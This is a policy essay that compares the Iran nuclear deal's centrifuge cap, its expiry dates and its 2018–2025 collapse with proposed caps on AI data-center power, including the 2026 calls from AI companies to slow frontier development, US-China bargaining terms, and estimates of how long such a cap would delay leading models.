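A cap that inspectors can verify can still end early if a party stops complying. The nuclear deal with Iran limited the country's main enrichment plant to 5,060 centrifuges for ten years, but the limit held for just under five. Although the United States left the deal early, the cap would have come under strain anyway, because Iran's leaders wanted almost 40 times as much enrichment capacity as it allowed.

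### Iran's civil fuel needs

The Wisconsin Project, the research group that publishes Iran Watch, estimated in late 2015 that fueling Bushehr, Iran's only power reactor, would take about 100,000 separative work units (SWU) a year. Iran's IR-1 centrifuges had averaged 0.79 SWU a year each, so Iran would need about 126,500 of them. The 5,060 that the 2015 nuclear deal allowed would have taken about 25 years to enrich enough uranium for one year's fuel.

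Iran could accept such a small plant because it did not need the fuel. Russia had a ten-year contract to supply all the fuel for the Bushehr reactor, and an earlier agreement reportedly promised fuel for the reactor's whole life. But a foreign supplier can stop deliveries, and Iran's leaders wanted their own industry. *Iran Nuclear Deal Timeline* (Chin and Lincy, 2017) cites an October 2015 letter in which Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei called on the government to plan for 190,000 SWU a year within 15 years. Natanz already had room for more than 50,000 centrifuges, which could do over 180,000 SWU a year if they were all IR-2m machines rated at 3.67 SWU a year each.

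The table compares these capacities with the 5,000 SWU needed for a bomb, starting from natural uranium.

| Capacity (SWU per year) | Share of Bushehr's fuel | Time to do 5,000 SWU |
|---|---|---|
| 5,060, the cap | 5% | 1 year |
| 12,500, allowed by the end of year 13 | 13% | 5 months |
| 100,000, enough for Bushehr | 100% | 18 days |
| 190,000, Khamenei's goal | 190% | 10 days |

No single limit could both give other governments a year's warning and let Iran fuel one reactor. The negotiators postponed the conflict between these two goals by giving the limits expiry dates.

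### The case for and against expiry dates

The limits and the penalties behind them were due to end in stages, which Chin and Lincy set out.

| Date | What would have changed |
|---|---|
| October 2023 | Iran would get a second round of sanctions relief |
| January 2024 | Iran could start making limited numbers of advanced centrifuges |
| October 2025 | The UN Security Council resolution endorsing the deal would end |
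| January 2026 | The limit of 5,060 machines would end, and Iran could use other enrichment methods |
| January 2031 | The limits of 3.67% and 300 kg would end, and Iran could enrich at Fordow again |

The main argument for expiry dates is that Iran would probably not have signed without them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty sets no ceiling on civil enrichment, so a permanent cap would have left Iran with fewer rights than other members. Some inspections were also due to last much longer than the cap. Iran promised to seek ratification of the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors wider access and has no end date. Supporters could hope that by 2031 Iran would have more to lose from a breakout and the IAEA would know Iran's program far better.

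Critics could reply that a government that wanted a bomb could simply comply, collect the sanctions relief and wait. After 15 years, Iran could have enriched uranium to any level, including weapons-grade, without breaking the deal. With an enrichment capacity of 190,000 SWU a year and a large store of reactor fuel to start from, it could have enriched enough uranium for one bomb in about three days.

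The deal contained a test that could have answered part of this objection. The second round of sanctions relief could come early if the IAEA concluded that all of Iran's nuclear material was in peaceful use. But the negotiators let the limits on Iran expire on fixed dates. If they had also made the end of the limits depend on the IAEA's conclusion, Iran would have had a reason to satisfy the inspectors and could not simply have waited. Iran might well have refused, since the IAEA can take many years to reach such a conclusion and foreign governments might have tried to influence the agency.

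### From compliance to collapse

In July 2017 Chin and Lincy judged that Iran was largely keeping to the nuclear deal's limits, although it had twice exceeded the 130-ton limit on heavy water, a material used in some reactors that produce plutonium. Until then the Trump administration had also certified Iran's compliance, which it had to do every 90 days to keep US sanctions suspended. The administration withdrew from the deal in May 2018.

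Iran kept to the main limits for about another year and then dropped them one at a time. In July 2019 it let its stock grow past 300 kg and enriched above 3.67%. It abandoned the research limits in September and resumed enrichment at Fordow in November. In January 2020 it announced that it would no longer accept any limit on the number of its centrifuges, but it did not enrich with better machines at its main plant until late that year. It began enriching to 20% in January 2021 and to 60% in April. The limit on machines lasted longer in practice than the limits on output, probably because a stockpile can grow without new equipment, while new cascades take months to install.

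The next table shows Iran's capacity through these changes. The estimates come from different analysts and do not all cover the same plants, so small differences between them mean little.

| Date | Capacity (SWU per year) | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| October 2015 | 7,100 | About 9,000 IR-1s enriching at Natanz, at 0.79 SWU each |
| January 2016 | 4,000 | The 5,060 permitted IR-1s, at the same rating |
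| September 2022 | 16,600 | Estimated total |
| February 2025 | 33,400 | Machines enriching at the main Natanz plant |
| June 2025 | About 47,000 | Lincy and Milhollin's estimate of 130 SWU a day, over a full year |

By September 2022, Iran's enrichment capacity had already passed the 12,500 SWU that its long-term plan would have allowed at the start of 2029. It nearly tripled over the next 33 months.

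Before the deal, when Iran faced sanctions but no negotiated limits, its enrichment program grew quickly. The Wisconsin Project lists 656 IR-1 centrifuges installed at Natanz in February 2007, a few months after the Security Council demanded that Iran stop enriching, and 15,420 in November 2013. An interim agreement then took effect, and the number barely changed until Iran began removing machines in 2015. The program grew quickly again after the negotiated limits lapsed. Other things changed over those years too, but this is fairly good evidence that the limits restrained Iran while they were in force.

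### Iran after the strikes

The Israeli and American attacks of June 2025 left Iran with no known working enrichment plant, which no agreement had done. UN sanctions returned in September, 20 days before the Security Council resolution and its procedure for restoring them were due to expire.

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026 and again targeted nuclear sites, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. A memorandum ended the war in June. AP's *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026) reports that, under a draft US officials read to journalists, Iran would at least dilute its enriched uranium and Washington would waive sanctions without permanently ending them. The two sides left the rest of the nuclear program to two months of further talks, according to Arab News'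 *The interim US-Iran deal leaves the fate of Tehran’s nuclear program* (2026).

*U.S. and Iran Reportedly Weigh Memorandum That Would Freeze Enrichment* (Latin Times, 2026) reported that one version under discussion that month would have had Iran stop enriching for 15 to 20 years and dismantle its facilities. That version is far stricter than the 2015 deal, but it would also expire. By October, Washington may no longer have insisted on zero enrichment. *US enrichment stance unclear as Vance urges 'meaningful' Iran cuts* (Al-Monitor, 2026) reported that it was unclear whether Vice President JD Vance was softening the demand or describing a first step.

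The talks stalled in November over the enriched uranium, according to webindia123's *Iran-US negotiations stalled over uranium enrichment dispute, mediators warn of renewed conflict* (2026). On 12 November President Trump wrote that the United States did not need a deal and told Vance to focus on domestic matters, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026). The Jerusalem Post's *JD Vance coordinates diplomatic outreach to Iran through Qatar, UAE* reports that Vance has also met Qatari and Emirati officials to seek a diplomatic end to the conflict.

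Inspectors have no access to any of the bombed sites. Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* that the IAEA's only inspections in the latest quarter were at Bushehr, and that Iran has not said what happened to its highly enriched uranium. The IAEA has seen regular traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels, where it believes Iran stores much of that uranium. The Arms Control Association thinks the agency may fear that Iran is moving some of the uranium to the uninspected enrichment plant in the same area. Iran's enrichment capacity is probably far below what it was in early 2025, but outsiders can no longer give a figure.

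### Failures of design and of politics

A political decision ended the Iran nuclear deal. The United States withdrew while the IAEA was still confirming that Iran was within the main limits, so the cause was not poor counting or a secret plant. If the parties had kept to the deal, Iran would have been allowed enrichment capacity of roughly 7,500 SWU a year by the end of 2026. It had about six times that much by June 2025.

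The deal's design did make leaving easy, though. The United States had suspended most of its sanctions by executive waiver, so a new president could restore them without asking Congress. Iran still had its engineers and workshops, and about 13,000 surplus centrifuges in storage. Either side could take back most of what it had given within a few years. That probably helped them sign in 2015, since neither had to trust the other much, but it also meant that little would keep the cap in force once one government changed its mind.

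The expiry dates are a separate weakness and did not cause the collapse, since Iran passed every major limit years before it was due to end. The dates may have contributed indirectly, because American critics could argue that staying in gained less if Iran would soon be free to expand anyway. It was at least as reasonable to conclude that the United States should stay, because ten years of limits were worth more than the two and a half it stayed for.

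The political problem would be worse for an AI agreement. The six powers could punish Iran without much harm to themselves, but if the United States and China capped each other's data centers, no stronger outside power could make either of them stay in the agreement.

### The growth that a power cap would have to stop

Unlike Iran's enrichment cap, which restricted a fuel industry that did not yet exist, a cap on data-center power would restrict construction already under way. Epoch AI tracks the largest AI data center by IT power.

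| Date | Largest site | IT power |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Google, Papillion | 237 MW |
| June 2025 | Amazon, New Carlisle | 398 MW |
| March 2026 | Amazon, New Carlisle | 910 MW |
| June 2026 | xAI, Colossus 2 | 946 MW |
| October 2026 (projected) | Amazon, New Carlisle | 1,037 MW |
| February 2027 (projected) | xAI, Colossus 2 | 1,531 MW |
| May 2028 (projected) | Microsoft, Fairwater Wisconsin | 2,263 MW |

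Since mid-2024 the record has doubled about every ten months. If the New Carlisle site kept to its schedule, it passed 1 gigawatt in October. The projections imply slower growth from here, since the record would take from June 2026 until about March 2028 to double. The slowdown may be real, or Epoch AI may just not have found the sites that will lead in 2028 yet.

A limit of 1 gigawatt of IT power per site, agreed today, would conflict with xAI's plans within three months, which makes it harder to agree to. It would be easier to carry out than Iran's cap, which required Iran to disconnect thousands of working centrifuges, because governments could leave every existing site running and stop only the extensions.

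The difficulty would grow with time, because customers use the same machines as researchers. The company in Larsen and Dean's example spends 19% of its computing on customers. If its power were fixed, its chips became 40% more efficient each year, and customer demand for computing doubled each year, customers would need all of its computing in between four and five years. If they started with 51%, the share that Larsen and Dean would like to see, they would need all of it in under two years.

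Long before that point, the company would have to turn customers away, cut its research or press for a higher limit. People who want a cap to slow research would welcome research cuts. But hospitals, software firms and ordinary users would also ask the government to raise the limit, and they would have a better case than Iran had. Iran could buy reactor fuel from Russia, whereas under a cap that covered all the leading countries, nobody would have much spare computing to sell.

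For both uranium enrichment and AI, a capacity limit tight enough to give a long warning falls far below what a commercial operator would want to build. Iran's cap, which gave a year's warning, allowed about a twentieth of the enrichment capacity needed to fuel one reactor. A 100-megawatt data center full of H100s would take roughly a year to complete a 10^27 FLOP training run, and it is about a tenth the size of the largest site today.

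### The 2026 proposals to slow AI

Until 2026, most calls to restrain AI development came from outside the companies doing it. In June 2026, Anthropic published a post by its co-founder Jack Clark and Marina Favaro, who leads its research institute. The company said it wanted the world to have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development, so that society and research on controlling AI could keep up (Quartz, 2026). In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary (Fortune, 2026).

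Both appeals asked for the ability to slow down, but on 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for an actual slowdown. *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* (Isaac, 2026) quotes his essay, in which he argued that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing the risks can keep up. He also called for independent auditors and international cooperation on rules. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed the same day. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes the four largest AI labs setting aside years of feuds within nine hours.

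Isaac's account mentions no ceiling on power or chips. Amodei's proposal concerns the rate at which models improve, so it could lead to several of the measures discussed earlier, including limits on research computing. The companies were also still expanding. Anthropic uses both New Carlisle and Colossus 2, and New Carlisle is planned to reach 1,925 megawatts in March 2028. This expansion doesn't contradict Amodei's proposal if the new computing goes to customers and safety research, but outsiders can't check that without audited accounts of the kind Larsen and Dean propose.

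President Trump rejected the idea almost at once. He called the warnings exaggerated and blamed "negative forces", according to NPR's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). The next day he wrote that the only guardrail the country needed was a strong and smart president. Garekar (2026) writes in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that Trump sees AI as a contest with China that the United States has to win, and that Congress is divided and inactive. She thinks major safety laws or global cooperation are unlikely before a serious incident.

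China's government objected too, for a different reason. Amodei had also urged Washington to keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China and warned that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger to the world. The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026) reports that the Chinese foreign ministry called this fear-mongering. According to ChinaTechNews' *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026), many in China saw the calls for a slowdown as an attempt to preserve the American lead.

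Both governments were willing to talk. Trump and President Xi Jinping met in late September, and the American side announced afterwards that they had agreed to begin a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Anadolu Agency's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). A month later Foreign Minister Wang Yi called on the two countries to discuss global rules and keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). Beijing's position is therefore compatible with shared rules, but it is much harder to reconcile with a slowdown during which the United States stays ahead and keeps its chip restrictions.

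### Terms that China might accept

Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not sign a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They conclude that the United States should be ready to threaten to throttle China's AI progress, and should offer to give up the threat in return for both countries slowing down.

The Iran deal similarly combined the threat of sanctions with an offer of relief. The offer seems to have been essential, because Iran kept adding centrifuges under sanctions and stopped when it had something to gain by stopping. China is also much better placed to resist than Iran was. It has a large chip industry, and a threat to throttle China would give it another reason to expand that industry.

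Suppose each country may run 1 gigawatt of data centers, but American companies have Rubins while Chinese companies can get only chips like the H100. On the earlier figures, the American gigawatt would have 3.65 times the computing of the Chinese one. Equal limits in megawatts would preserve the American advantage, which Goldstein and Salib think China would refuse to accept. Equal limits in H100-equivalents would avoid this.

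Lifting the chip restrictions is the obvious concession for Washington to offer, but unlike sanctions relief, which gave Iran money, it would give China more of what the agreement is supposed to limit. Under a cap in megawatts, replacing H100s with Rubins would multiply China's computing power by 3.65. Under a cap adjusted for chip performance, China's total computing power would stay the same and need only about a quarter of the electricity. The United States could then offer better chips as a real benefit without raising China's allowance.

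If China later left the agreement, it would still have the chips. In 2018, by contrast, the United States could withdraw Iran's sanctions relief with a signature. Chips that needed a renewable license would let the United States withdraw the benefit, but China would be unlikely to build its industry on machines that a rival could switch off. Both countries would have to accept some risk of being left worse off if the other quit.

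Sam Altman has suggested a personal incentive, telling Fortune that Trump and Xi could win the Nobel Peace Prize for an agreement. Prestige may help get a deal signed, but it does less to keep it in force under the next leader.

### How much time a temporary cap buys

Some people expect demand to overwhelm any fixed limit, while others want a cap in order to gain time. Both can be right, because a cap can gain time without being permanent. How much time it gains depends on what else is improving.

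Suppose that without a cap, the power of the largest site keeps doubling every ten months and chips become 40% more efficient each year. Its computing then grows about 3.2-fold a year. With its power fixed, it grows 1.4-fold. If better algorithms also divide the computing needed for a given ability by a each year, a capped developer reaches the level that an uncapped one would reach after two years after

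T = 2 × ln(3.2a) ÷ ln(1.4a) years

The delay is T minus two years. A performance-adjusted cap cancels the gains from better chips, so 1.4a becomes a. The table uses the earlier estimates of algorithmic progress.

| Yearly reduction in computing needed (a) | Delay from a fixed power cap | Delay from a performance-adjusted cap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9 years | No end |
| 3.2 times | 13 months | 24 months |
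| 6 times | 9 months | 16 months |
| 10 times | 8 months | 12 months |
| 60 times | 4–5 months | 7 months |

The delays would be longer if the cap lasted more than two years, or if less computing slowed the search for better algorithms. That slowdown seems likely, since researchers test their ideas by running experiments. The delays would be shorter if developers could link several capped sites for one training run, or if power would have grown more slowly anyway, as Epoch AI projects.

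A fixed power cap could plausibly delay the leading models by between several months and a little over a year. That is close to the year Larsen and Dean hope to gain by limiting research computing. Such a delay would be of little use if the safety problem takes decades to solve, as Scher and colleagues think it could.

A cap that loosens slowly may also be easier to keep in place. Iran's long-term plan would have let its enrichment capacity grow by about 35% a year between years 10 and 13 of the deal. A fixed limit in megawatts would have a similar effect, letting computing grow by about 40% a year as chips improved. Companies could serve more customers each year without asking for more power, which would ease the pressure to abandon the cap. People who want a strict limit on computing would consider this growth a loophole.

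Short caps also fit political timetables better. The United States left the Iran deal 28 months after it took effect, under a president who had not negotiated it. A one-year cap starting in early 2027 would end before the next American president takes office in January 2029. A 20-year agreement would have to survive five presidential elections and at least one change of leadership in China.

A short cap still needs a plan for what comes after it. For nearly five years, Iran's main enrichment plant ran no more than the permitted number of centrifuges, but in that time the parties never agreed on what should replace the limit when it ended. AI companies and governments would have less time, so they would need to decide before the cap began how to use the delay, whether for research, inspections or further agreement.
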